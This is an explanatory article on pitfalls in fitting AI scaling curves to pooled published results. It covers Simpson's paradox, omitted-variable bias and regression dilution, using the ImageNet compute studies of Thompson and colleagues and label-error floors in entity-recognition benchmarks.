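# Pitfalls of fitting scaling relationships to pooled published results

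## How pooled scaling curves are made and where Simpson's paradox enters

A scaling relationship is a fitted curve that gives an AI system's performance as a function of a resource, usually training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Performance tends to improve smoothly as training compute grows. Developers use scaling curves to decide how large a model to train, forecasters extend them to estimate what later systems will do, and economists use them to divide past progress between bigger budgets and better methods. Lawmakers also rely on the link between compute and performance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the most advanced models, both set a threshold at 10^26 operations.

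Some researchers train a series of models to obtain a scaling curve. Others make a pooled estimate by fitting one curve to results that many developers have already published, often over several years. Pooling costs little and covers a wide range of compute, but the models differ in much besides compute. Newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods, so a curve fitted to old and new models together mixes the two effects. This is a case of omitted-variable bias, which in its most extreme form produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

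### Training compute and the power law

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers seldom publish the total, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applied this rule to 809 language models. The rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and the paper lists Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has about those dimensions, at 10^23.9,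 or about 7.9 × 10^23.

The rule fits pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend significant compute on later stages and on generating synthetic data, so the total depends on which of these are counted.

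If compute estimates are wrong by the same factor for every model, the scaling curve shifts sideways but its slope doesn't change, as *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance-pricing models, notes. In pooled data, the error varies with the developer and the year, so it can change the slope. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. If such overestimates are concentrated among the newest and best models, they stretch the upper end of the compute axis and make the fitted curve too flat.

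Most scaling relationships take the form of a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For language models the second quantity is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The standard equation is

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The floor is the loss that remains however much compute one spends, since no model can predict every word of a text. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the part above the floor shrinks. With α = 0.1, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.1), or 79%, of the loss above the floor. Halving that part takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute.

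Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss − floor) = log A − α × log C

which is a straight line on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis is a tenfold change. To read the slope, one picks two points on the line and divides the vertical distance by the horizontal distance. The slope of a scaling relationship is thus the change in the performance measure, usually logged, for each tenfold increase in compute.

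Plotting the raw loss without subtracting the floor makes the scaling exponent look too small. Suppose the floor is 1.9, a model's loss is 2.9, and α = 0.1. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to about 2.69, so the measured slope on log-log axes is −0.032 instead of −0.1. Over the next tenfold increase, the slope shrinks to −0.027, and the line appears to bend as if compute were losing its effect.

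Many pooled estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, since developers publish scores far more often. A score is the share of test questions a model answers correctly, so it cannot exceed 100%, but a straight line fitted to raw scores eventually does. To avoid this, Mertens and colleagues convert each score y to its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), before they fit a line. Their slope is 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, which is enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

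Calling these fits "laws" overstates what they show. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a theory review, cautions that the exponents are not necessarily universal and that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

### Controlled sweeps and pooled estimates

A controlled sweep trains one recipe at several sizes. The recipe is everything about the training except its scale: the architecture, the data and the procedure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They kept the ratio of depth to width constant but tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately across sizes, because the best rate changes with size. Then they subtracted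 a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the runs of at least 10^16 FLOP that no run using less compute had beaten. Since the recipe is the same at every point, the slope of such a line measures the effect of scale.

Sweeps can still mislead, especially outside the range they cover. The two best-known, by Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022, the "Chinchilla" paper), led to different conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a sweep of models that search for the formula behind a set of numbers. The share of problems solved followed a power law across three orders of magnitude of compute, and the paper extrapolates this to predict a share of 0.8 at 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Because a share cannot exceed 1, the power law must eventually fail, and the forecast holds only if that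 happens above 0.8.

Researchers pool published results mainly because large sweeps cost too much to run. The sweeps by Gundlach and colleagues stop at about 10^18 FLOP. An Epoch AI newsletter essay describes using these runs to infer gains at 10^23 FLOP as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and the thresholds in the American laws are three orders higher still. A sweep at that scale would need several enormous runs, most of them producing models that the developer would have no other use for. Few organisations could pay for one, and those that could have reasons to keep the results private. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 sweep, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "labs rarely share this kind of data", which includes even the loss of each released model. When OpenAI published its own record in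 November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged that competitors would learn from it where the company stood, but judged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that shared safety measures mattered more.

That leaves outsiders with whatever developers have released. Each model in a pooled dataset needs an estimate of its training compute, a measure of its capability and a release date. Epoch AI points out that the first two are often missing or poor. Developers withhold compute figures, and models reach the maximum score on a benchmark too soon for it to show a long trend.

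Mertens and colleagues had to combine several sources to build their dataset. They took scores and parameter counts from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. For 87 more models they used a leaderboard that mixes independent tests with scores reported by the developers. They gathered token counts by hand from papers and model pages, and for 16 models, including large proprietary ones, they fell back on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without those estimates. Many of the leaderboard entries are also variants of one another. About 770 of them derive from 211 base models, and a variant normally inherits its base model's token count. The 809 points therefore contain far fewer than 809 separate observations of compute.

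### Three generations of models

An invented dataset with a known true slope makes it easy to see how pooling affects the slope. Suppose there are three generations of models, A, B and C, each with three models of different sizes. Within each generation, the models share a recipe, and each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 2 points to the score. Each new generation has a better recipe than the last.

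| Generation | Scores | Compute if budgets rise (FLOP) | Compute if budgets fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 22, 24 | 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 |
| B | 30, 32, 34 | 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 |
| C | 40, 42, 44 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 | 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 |

When budgets rise, an ordinary least-squares line through all nine models has a slope of 4.4 points per tenfold compute, more than twice the true slope of 2. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error, because the line accounts for 93% of the variation in scores.

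The 4.4 is a weighted average of two slopes. The within-generation slope is 2. The between-generation slope is that of a line through the three generation averages, which are 22 points at 10^21 FLOP, 32 at 10^23 and 42 at 10^25. Each step adds 10 points for two tenfolds of compute, so that slope is 5. In symbols,

pooled slope = w × (within-generation slope) + (1 − w) × (between-generation slope)

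The weight w is the share of the variation in log compute that lies within generations. In log10 units, the three models in each generation are at −1, 0 and +1 relative to their generation's average, so their squared distances sum to 2, or 6 across the three generations. The generation averages are at −2, 0 and +2 relative to the overall average, so their squared distances sum to 8, or 24 when each average is counted once for each of its three models. The total is 30, so w = 6/30 = 0.2, and the pooled slope is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4.

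If the scores stay the same but compute budgets fall from one generation to the next, generation A has the largest models and generation C the smallest. Ten times the compute still adds 2 points within each generation, but the slope across generation averages turns negative, at −5. The pooled slope becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.6, so someone who saw only the pooled line would conclude that more compute makes models worse.

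This second case is a true Simpson reversal. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described the effect around 1900, and it is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic: a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older on average, just as the high-scoring generation in the falling-budget case has little compute.

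The same article distinguishes a strict reversal from the broader amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the association in any of the groups. With rising budgets, the invented data show the amalgamation paradox without a reversal. The slopes within the three generations and the pooled slope are all positive, but the pooled slope is the largest. This inflation is harder to notice than a reversal because the pooled slope has the expected sign.

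Both effects occur only when the groups differ in compute. If all three generations had covered the same range, say 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, their averages would not differ in compute, w would be 1, and the pooled slope would be exactly 2, however much better the later recipes were.

Reversals occur among real neural networks. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) examined networks from a competition to predict which trained models would do best on new data. In one task, a candidate predictor based on weight size rose with model quality within every sub-group but fell with quality when the sub-groups were pooled.

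The falling-budget case has a partial counterpart in training compute. Mertens and colleagues use outside estimates to put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at 10^27.6 FLOP. McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. On Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks, 机器之心 reports 137 for GPT-4.5 and between 170 and 179 for four Claude models released in 2026. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, at least some newer models reached far higher scores with a small fraction of the compute. A pooled line that gives heavy weight to such pairs will tilt downward, even though no one believes that extra compute lowered GPT-4.5's score.

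### The missing variable

The weighted average tells how far a pooled slope is off when the groups are known. A more general formula covers any cause that an analyst leaves out. Write x for the logarithm of compute and g for the generation (1, 2 or 3), and suppose that

score = a + b × x + c × g

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute with the recipe fixed, and c is the gain from moving one generation ahead with compute fixed. Let f be the slope of a line that predicts g from x, in other words the number of generations by which models advance, on average, for each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst who fits the scores to x alone will then find

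pooled slope = b + c × f

The error, c × f, is the effect of the missing variable times how much that variable changes with compute. With rising budgets, b = 2, c = 6 and f = 0.4, so the formula gives 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4. With falling budgets, f is −0.4. The recipes must also have improved much faster to produce the same scores with less compute, so c rises to 14 and the formula gives 2 − 5.6 = −3.6.

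The values of c can also be converted into compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points, a gain of 6 points is equivalent to three tenfold increases, so an old recipe would need a thousand times as much compute to match its successor. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. With falling budgets, it is ten million per generation, or seven tenfold increases.

The error disappears only if c or f is zero, and in AI neither has stayed at zero for long. Methods improved almost every year, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about tenfold every 20 months. When c and f are both positive, the slope is usually too steep.

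The obvious remedy is to add the missing variable to the regression. With a separate starting level for each generation, a regression on the invented data returns a slope of exactly 2 in both cases. Mertens and colleagues do something similar with real models, using a separate level for each of three release periods and for each major developer. Their slope of 0.79 therefore compares models of different sizes after allowing for who made them and when. But a developer may change its recipe several times within a period, and no public dataset records recipes in full. Even after these corrections, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. The 0.79 is too high if the better recipes went to the larger models, and too low if they went to the smaller ones.

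There may also be no single slope. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute, they found a slope of 1.10 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. The difference matters for the paper's main conclusion, that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, the score rose by 2.5 log-odds and compute by 3.7 orders of magnitude. With a slope of 0.79, compute accounts for 2.9 log-odds, more than the entire rise, while with a slope of 0.47 it accounts for 1.7, or about 70%.

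In the invented generations, a better recipe raises the line without changing its slope. Real recipes can change the slope too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, to the way economists measure technical progress. Economists attribute to technical progress whatever growth is left after counting the growth in inputs, and analysts likewise attribute to algorithmic progress whatever compute does not explain. This method assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale. If it helps large runs more, the estimate depends on how large the runs were, and no single number for algorithmic progress is correct.

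### Two questions for one curve

People use a scaling curve to answer two similar-sounding questions. The first is what will happen if compute keeps growing at its usual rate and methods improve along with it. The second is what will happen if only compute changes. In causal inference terms, the first question is about observing a model with a certain compute, and the second is about intervening to set its compute while leaving everything else the same.

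A pooled slope of 4.4 suits the first question because it describes how scores have risen with compute while recipes were also improving. A fourth generation that kept to the pattern would land fairly close to the line. For the second question, the slope is far too steep. Scaling generation C's recipe from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP raises the score by 4 points, from 44 to 48, but the pooled slope predicts a rise of 8.8. The error is larger for small runs. With the same recipe, a run of 10^20 FLOP would score 32, while the pooled line gives 18.8. A policymaker who trusted the pooled line would overestimate the gain from more compute and underestimate how well a small run can score with a modern recipe.

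The first question assumes that things continue "as before", which can stop being true without warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's published record of 13 models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in January 2026 would have been wrong within months, despite having good data and a good fit.

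The condition "only compute changes" is also imprecise. Holding the recipe fixed makes sense when the question is about one training run. But a developer with more compute also runs more experiments and finds better recipes, so across a company or industry, better methods are partly an effect of compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in medicine. If a drug works by producing a chemical in the blood, an analyst who compares only patients with equal levels of that chemical will find that the drug does nothing. The article stresses that the correct comparison depends on what causes what, which statistics alone cannot settle because different causal structures can generate identical data. To forecast the progress of AI agents under slower compute growth, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, had to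 assume a model of how investment in compute leads to better algorithms.

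## Image classification: error and compute across 1,527 papers

One of the earliest large pooled estimates concerns image classification, the task of assigning a photograph to the right category. In July 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 papers in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* to estimate how much extra computing power better results had required. They concluded that progress along the same lines would soon cost too much to continue. In 2022, they expanded the study to 1,527 papers and reached the same conclusion. Their estimate of the increase in compute needed to halve the error rate on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 500-fold, as reported by the software news site InfoQ (2021), to more than 5,000-fold.

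ImageNet is a collection of photographs that crowdworkers sorted into 1,000 categories, with about 1.26 million photographs for training. Error rates in this section are top-1 error, the share of test photographs for which a model's top-ranked category is wrong. Neural networks began winning the annual ImageNet competition in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet. By 2022 the lowest published error rate was 9%.

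### From 1,527 papers to 80 models

Thompson and colleagues searched a public archive of research papers for results on 12 benchmarks in images, text and speech, and read the papers by hand. They left out generative models of language and audio, because those tasks have no exact right answers. The papers reported scores for 785 models, but most of the papers gave no details of compute. The team therefore estimated compute in two ways, depending on what each paper disclosed.

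Operations could be counted for 91 models, by multiplying the operations in one pass through the network by the number of passes and adding up all the stages of training. The "hardware burden", which is the number of processors times the speed of each processor times the training time, could be calculated for 114 models. It measures the arithmetic the chips could have done at full speed, so it overstates the compute of any run that used its chips inefficiently.

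Only 11 models had both compute figures, and 194, about a quarter of the 785, had at least one. No models for CIFAR-100, a smaller image benchmark, or for face detection had either. Papers that omit compute may also differ from papers that report it, a selection problem that comes up again in the studies of network pruning. The study's main regression uses 80 models, all tested on ImageNet.

A second ImageNet regression uses hardware burden and has 104 models, but only 36 had enough reported data to calculate it. For the rest, the team estimated hardware burden from operation counts, using a line fitted to the 11 models that had both measures. About two thirds of the points in the second regression are therefore rescaled points from the first, so its similar result only weakly confirms the first.

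### The power law and its inverse

For the 80 models with operation counts, Thompson and colleagues fitted the equation

log(1/error) = a + b × log(compute)

which is a power law with no floor. They call 1/error "performance", so halving the error doubles the performance. The fitted b is 0.08, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.08), or 0.83. A model with 12% error would improve to 10%.

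Someone planning a training run usually has the opposite problem, to find the compute that a given error rate requires. Solving the equation for compute gives

compute = constant × performance^(1/b)

and 1/0.08 is 12.5. Halving the error therefore takes 2^12.5, or about 5,800, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 10.6 to 14.1, which corresponds to between 1,500 and 17,500 times the compute. The line explains 71% of the variance in log error.

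The theoretical minimum exponent is 4, far below the fitted 12.5. Neural networks tend to have more parameters than training examples, so a developer who adds examples must add parameters in proportion, and compute grows at least as the square of the number of examples. The prediction error shrinks at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and 16 (2⁴) times the compute. Because of the gap between the two exponents, the team suggested that much more efficient methods might exist.

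In 2020, Thompson and colleagues estimated the power at 9. They fitted 51 ImageNet models and found a slope of 0.11, and the fit explained 43% of the variance. Their confidence interval ran from 7 to 13.9, which includes the 2022 result. The compute measure also changed. The 2020 regression used the operations in a single pass through the network, which the team inferred from the number of parameters for some models. But the 2022 paper also uses compute per pass in its comparison with other studies, and there it gives a power of 12.2 for the field. The additional models probably account for more of the change than the new measure does.

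Inverting the slopes of 0.11 and 0.08 gives 512 and 5,800 times the compute for the same improvement, although the slopes look similar on a graph. The regression table in the 2022 paper lists the slope as −0.082 (negative because the table uses log error instead of its inverse), which gives a power of 12.2 and about 4,700 times the compute. Rounding 0.082 to 0.08 before inverting it raises the compute estimate by almost a quarter.

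The 2022 line fits better, but its slope isn't necessarily closer to the effect of compute. In the example with invented generations of models, the fitted line explained 93% of the variation even though its slope was more than twice the true one.

### Adding a year term

The 80 models come from different years, so the regression on compute alone omits improvements in methods. Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication as a proxy for these improvements. The slope on compute fell from −0.082 to −0.065, the log of the error fell by 0.022 per year at fixed compute, and the share of variance explained rose from 71% to 82%.

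A tenfold increase in compute lowers log error by 0.065, and a year of better methods lowers it by 0.022. A year of better methods therefore lowers error as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.022/0.065) = 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and three years lower it about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

Compute by itself now looks less effective. With a slope of 0.065, the power is 15.4, and halving the error with fixed methods takes about 43,000 times the compute, instead of 4,700 to 5,800 times. With fixed compute, better methods would take almost 14 years to halve the error, since the log of 2 is 0.301 and each year contributes 0.022. In practice both changed. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of the largest models grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. At that pace, the log of the error would fall by 0.065 + 0.022 = 0.087 a year, and the error would halve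 every three and a half years, with compute responsible for three quarters of the improvement.

The omitted-variable formula shows why the bias was modest. Solving −0.082 = −0.065 − 0.022 × f gives f ≈ 0.77, where f is the average number of years by which models are newer for each tenfold increase in compute. Among these 80 models, those with ten times the compute were therefore only about nine months newer on average. Researchers published both large and small models in the same years, which kept compute from rising closely with date.

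The overlap was greater still in the 2020 data. Adding a year term of −0.04 raised the variance explained from 43% to 55%, but the slope on compute stayed at −0.11 because date and compute per pass were almost unrelated among the 51 models. In both versions, three years of better methods were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute.

A calendar year is a crude measure of a recipe, so the slope of 0.065 is still too steep if the teams with the most compute also had the best recipes of their year. The year term is also assumed to lower error by the same percentage at every scale. Some evidence from controlled sweeps supports this assumption. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Joel Hestness and colleagues, 2017) compared two language network designs and two training procedures, and found that error fell with the same exponent each time as training data grew.

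### Regression dilution

Badly measured compute causes a different error. Least squares assumes that the horizontal values are exact and that all the scatter is vertical. Random mistakes in the error rates move points up and down, and tend to average out. Random mistakes in compute move points sideways, which makes the cloud of points wider without making it taller, so the fitted line is too flat. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and for random errors that are unrelated to the true values it follows a simple formula:

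fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true log compute and N is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the true slope is 0.10 and noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the recorded compute figures. The fitted slope is then 0.08, and inverting it gives a power of 12.5 instead of 10. The estimated compute needed to halve the error is therefore about 5,800 times the starting amount instead of 1,024 times, which is almost six times too large.

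Errors need not be extreme to produce this much noise. The standard errors of the 2022 regression imply that log compute has a standard deviation of about 1 across the 80 models, or one order of magnitude. If noise makes up a fifth of that variance, its standard deviation is √0.2, or 0.45, so a typical figure would be off by a factor of 2.8.

Thompson and colleagues list several sources of such mistakes in their supplement. Papers give training times imprecisely and seldom state the numerical precision of the arithmetic, which affects how fast a chip runs. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, which alone can change the reported compute by a factor of 2.

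The 11 models with both compute measures give a rough idea of the noise. One measure explains 84% of the variance in the other. If the hardware figures were exact and all the disagreement came from the operation counts, the corrected slope would be 0.082/0.84, or 0.098, and the power would fall to 10.2. Halving the error would then take about 1,200 times the compute, instead of 4,700. If both measures were equally noisy, the corrected slope would be about 0.09 and the power 11.2, and halving the error would take about 2,300 times the compute. But 11 models is a small sample, and their papers disclosed the most, so the compute figures for the other models may well be worse.

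Another check is to swap the axes and predict log compute from log performance. The power is then the share of variance explained divided by the original slope, 0.712/0.082 = 8.7, so halving the error takes about 410 times the compute. This fit attributes all the scatter to compute, while the original attributes all of it to the error rate. If random noise were the only problem, the true power would lie somewhere between 8.7 and 12.2. The published confidence interval of 10.6 to 14.1 excludes much of that range because it reflects the limited sample of models but assumes every compute figure is correct.

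Adding a year term also worsens dilution. The year term absorbs the part of the true variation in compute that follows the calendar but none of the noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation and the slope shrinks further. Some of the fall from 0.082 to 0.065 may therefore come from dilution instead of a better estimate, in which case 43,000 is too high. Omitted methods make a pooled slope too steep and noise in compute makes it too flat, and the two errors need not cancel.

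### Forecasts for 5% and 1% error

Thompson and colleagues used their 2020 curves to estimate the compute needed to reduce ImageNet error from 11.5%, the best result at the time, to 5% and 1%. They based these projections on hardware burden, which they could calculate for only 13 ImageNet models. They fitted both a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by the same percentage, and what they call an exponential form, in which each tenfold increase adds the same amount to 1/error.

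The data from the 13 models did not show whether the power law or the exponential form was right. The power law explained 45% of the variance in its measure of performance, and the exponential form explained 48%. But they forecast very different compute requirements. Reaching 5% error would take 10^19 gigaflops (billions of operations) under the power law and 10^27 under the exponential form. Reaching 1% error would take 10^28 and 10^120, respectively.

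The arithmetic of the exponential form shows how it gets there. The fitted equation is

1/error = −4.15 + 0.87 × log10(gigaflops)

At 11.5% error, 1/error is 8.7, which gives between 10^14 and 10^15 gigaflops, close to the power law's figure. Going from 5% error to 1% raises 1/error from 20 to 100, which takes 80/0.87, or about 92, further tenfold increases in compute. Under the power law, the same improvement takes about nine. The two curves differ substantially only outside the range of the data.

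The 2022 paper repeated the analysis with more models. The table gives all figures in FLOP, so the 2020 numbers are 10^9 times larger than they would be in gigaflops.

| Version and curve | Best error at the time | Compute for the best error | Compute for 5% error | Compute for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, power law | 11.5% | 10^23 | 10^28 | 10^37 |
| 2020, exponential | 11.5% | 10^23 | 10^36 | 10^129 |
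| 2022, power law | 9.0% | 10^23 | 10^26 | 10^33 |
| 2022, exponential | 9.0% | 10^24 | 10^30 | 10^92 |

The team did not expect anyone to train such models. They offered the numbers as a measure of how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become. On the power law, the compute needed to reach 5% error fell from about 100,000 times that of the best existing result in 2020 to 567 times in 2022. Part of the drop is real progress, since the best error had fallen from 11.5% to 9%. The rest comes from the new slope. Starting from 11.5%, the 2022 power of 10.8 for hardware burden would have given about 8,000 times.

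The fit changed more for object detection, in which a model must locate and name every object in a photograph. On the MS COCO benchmark, the fitted slope rose from 0.02 in 2020 to 0.062 in 2022, and the compute the power law predicts for 30% error fell from 10^32 to 10^23 FLOP. The best error also fell from 46.7% to 38.7%, an improvement that would have taken about 6,000 times the compute on the 2020 curve. On the 2022 curve, 38.7% error corresponds to about 10^22 FLOP, less than the 2020 curve gave for 46.7%.

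The 2022 regressions include a third curve, which the targets don't use. In it, the error rate falls by 3.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted error is 23.1% at AlexNet's compute, 5% at about 10^5.5 times that compute, and zero at 10^7 times. Under the main power law, fitted to the same 80 models, an error of 5% takes 10^8.2 times AlexNet's compute and 1% takes 10^16.7 times. The straight line describes the existing models fairly well, explaining 62% of the variance, but its prediction of zero error is hardly credible.

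Thompson and colleagues preferred the power law because it explained 71% of the variance in log error, while the other curve explained 62% of the variance in error. These percentages are not directly comparable, and the gap between the curves might be larger or smaller on a common scale. A fairer test would fit each curve to the smaller models and compare how far off the predictions are for the larger ones, in percentage points of error.

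None of these curves has an error floor. If some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, 1% error may be unreachable with any amount of compute, and the same problem affects the study's still larger targets for entity recognition and translation. The 5% target was much closer than the 1% target. In 2022 the team estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars. California and New York have since used 10^26 as a threshold in their laws on advanced AI models.

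### Pooled results or controlled sweeps

Soon after the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* appeared, the writer Gwern Branwen objected to its whole approach. In a forum thread on 16 July 2020, Gwern asked why anyone would gather scattered results from the literature and ignore the researchers who had measured scaling directly in controlled sweeps, and listed a dozen papers reporting such sweeps. Another participant later replied that the study's tables included several of them. Gwern pointed out that those tables came from the version of 27 July 2022, two years after the comment, and the other participant conceded the point.

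Gwern was right about the 2020 text, whose 97 references include neither the 2017 sweeps by Hestness and colleagues nor the 2020 sweep by Kaplan and others. The 2022 version cites both, and in a section on the comparison, Thompson and colleagues defend pooling on two grounds.

Their main argument is that a sweep covers only the recipes its researchers chose to train, so it leaves out methods invented by others. Kaplan's team, for instance, studied only language models trained with the Adam optimiser. A pooled curve includes new methods as well as larger budgets, so it describes the progress of the field.

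They also argue that sweeps can make scaling look better than it is. If a researcher shrinks a good large model, the small versions may do very badly. The line through the results is then steep, which looks like a large return to compute but may only mean that the design works poorly at small sizes. Their extreme example is a network that becomes useless if its training uses one fewer operation, which would appear to scale almost infinitely well.

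Their main real example is NASNet, a family of image networks whose published results imply a power of 5.3, so that halving the error takes only about 40 times the compute. Extending the NASNet line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models of the time, gives a predicted error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the best result anyone had achieved. Since no NASNet had beaten the field in this way, the team concluded that the family doesn't scale up as well as its line suggests. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because it assumes that someone would have trained the large NASNet if it worked. EfficientNet, a family whose members have close to the lowest error at most levels of compute, has a power of 12.3, almost the same as the field's 12.2.

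The team partly acknowledges a difficulty with this defence. If the pooled curve includes better methods, it should improve faster with compute than a sweep does, and its power should be lower. Yet NASNet and ResNet, an older family of image networks, both improved faster than the field. The team attributes this to the poor performance of the small models, which would make the sweeps too optimistic. Another possible reason is regression dilution, which would make the pooled curve too pessimistic. Researchers who run a sweep know the compute of their own models, while the pooled figures come from papers that report compute incompletely. The agreement with EfficientNet doesn't show which explanation is right, because gains from better methods and losses from noisy compute figures could have roughly offset each other in the pooled slope.

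The compute targets are also harder to interpret when the fitted curve includes the effect of innovation. In the 2022 data, each tenfold increase in compute came with models about 0.77 years newer, so a curve without a year term includes about nine months of better methods in every tenfold step. An increase of 567 times is 2.75 steps, or about two years of progress in methods. A developer who used that much compute at once, with the methods of 2022, would probably not have reached 5% error. Waiting for better methods would have reduced the compute needed, and by the study's year term, better methods alone would take the error from 9% to 5% in about 12 years.

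## Benchmarks near their ceiling: entity recognition, translation and ImageNet

The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and colleagues, forecasts that cutting the error rate in entity recognition from 6.5% to 2% would take 10^43 gigaflops, or 10^52 FLOP. Cutting the error rate in English-to-French translation from 54.4% to 10% would take about as much computation. These forecasts are among the largest in the paper, and either run would cost roughly 10^35 dollars.

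These numbers are weak evidence of what compute can do, because a model could not reach either target just by getting better at the task. Many of the remaining "errors" in entity recognition are mistakes in the answer key, and reaching the translation target requires nearly the same wording as one particular human translator. Both benchmarks have an error floor, an error rate that remains however good the model is. Scores flatten, or saturate, as models approach it. The fitted power law has no floor, so it implies that enough compute could remove every remaining error.

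### Entity recognition

Entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. The usual test, CoNLL-2003, consists of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous category. A model's F1 score combines precision (the share of the names it marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the names in the text that it finds). A name counts as correct only if the model gets both its boundaries and its type right. The error rate is 100 minus F1, so the best F1 score in the 2020 data, 93.5, is an error rate of 6.5%.

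The annotators made mistakes, such as labelling the company William Hill as a person, and several teams have since corrected them. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *CrossWeigh*, had two people check every test sentence and changed 5.4% of them. Reiss and colleagues (2020) made wider corrections and estimated that 7.5% of the labels in the test set were wrong. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, used links from names to Wikipedia pages to find inconsistent labels, and changed 9.4% of the labels.

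Correcting the test labels removes much of the apparent error. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, trained three of the best models on the original training data and scored them against the old and the corrected test labels. With the corrected labels, the error rates fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, from 6.1% to 3.5% and from 5.6% to 2.9%. Rücker and Akbik found that 47% of a leading model's apparent errors were correct answers counted as wrong because of mistakes in the old labels. With their labels, the share was 6%.

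The apparent size of the floor depends on how many labels reviewers are willing to change. In *Named Entity Recognition*, Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019) replaced only the labels that the whole team was sure about, and the error rates of five models fell by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. Reviewers also disagree with one another. Rueda and colleagues compared two earlier corrected versions of the test and found 276 words with different labels. They agreed with one version on 69% of these words, with the other on 27%, and with neither on the rest.

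A model's measured error rate can fall below the share of wrong labels in the test set if the model learns the annotators' habits. The best error rate in 2020 was 6.5%, already below the 7.5% of labels that Reiss and colleagues found to be wrong. In headlines such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", which announce a game between two sports teams, the annotators consistently marked the second team as a place. The training data is labelled the same way, so a model learns to repeat the mistake and is scored as correct. If 9.4% of the test labels are wrong, a model with 2% error on the original test would have to repeat roughly four fifths of the mistakes.

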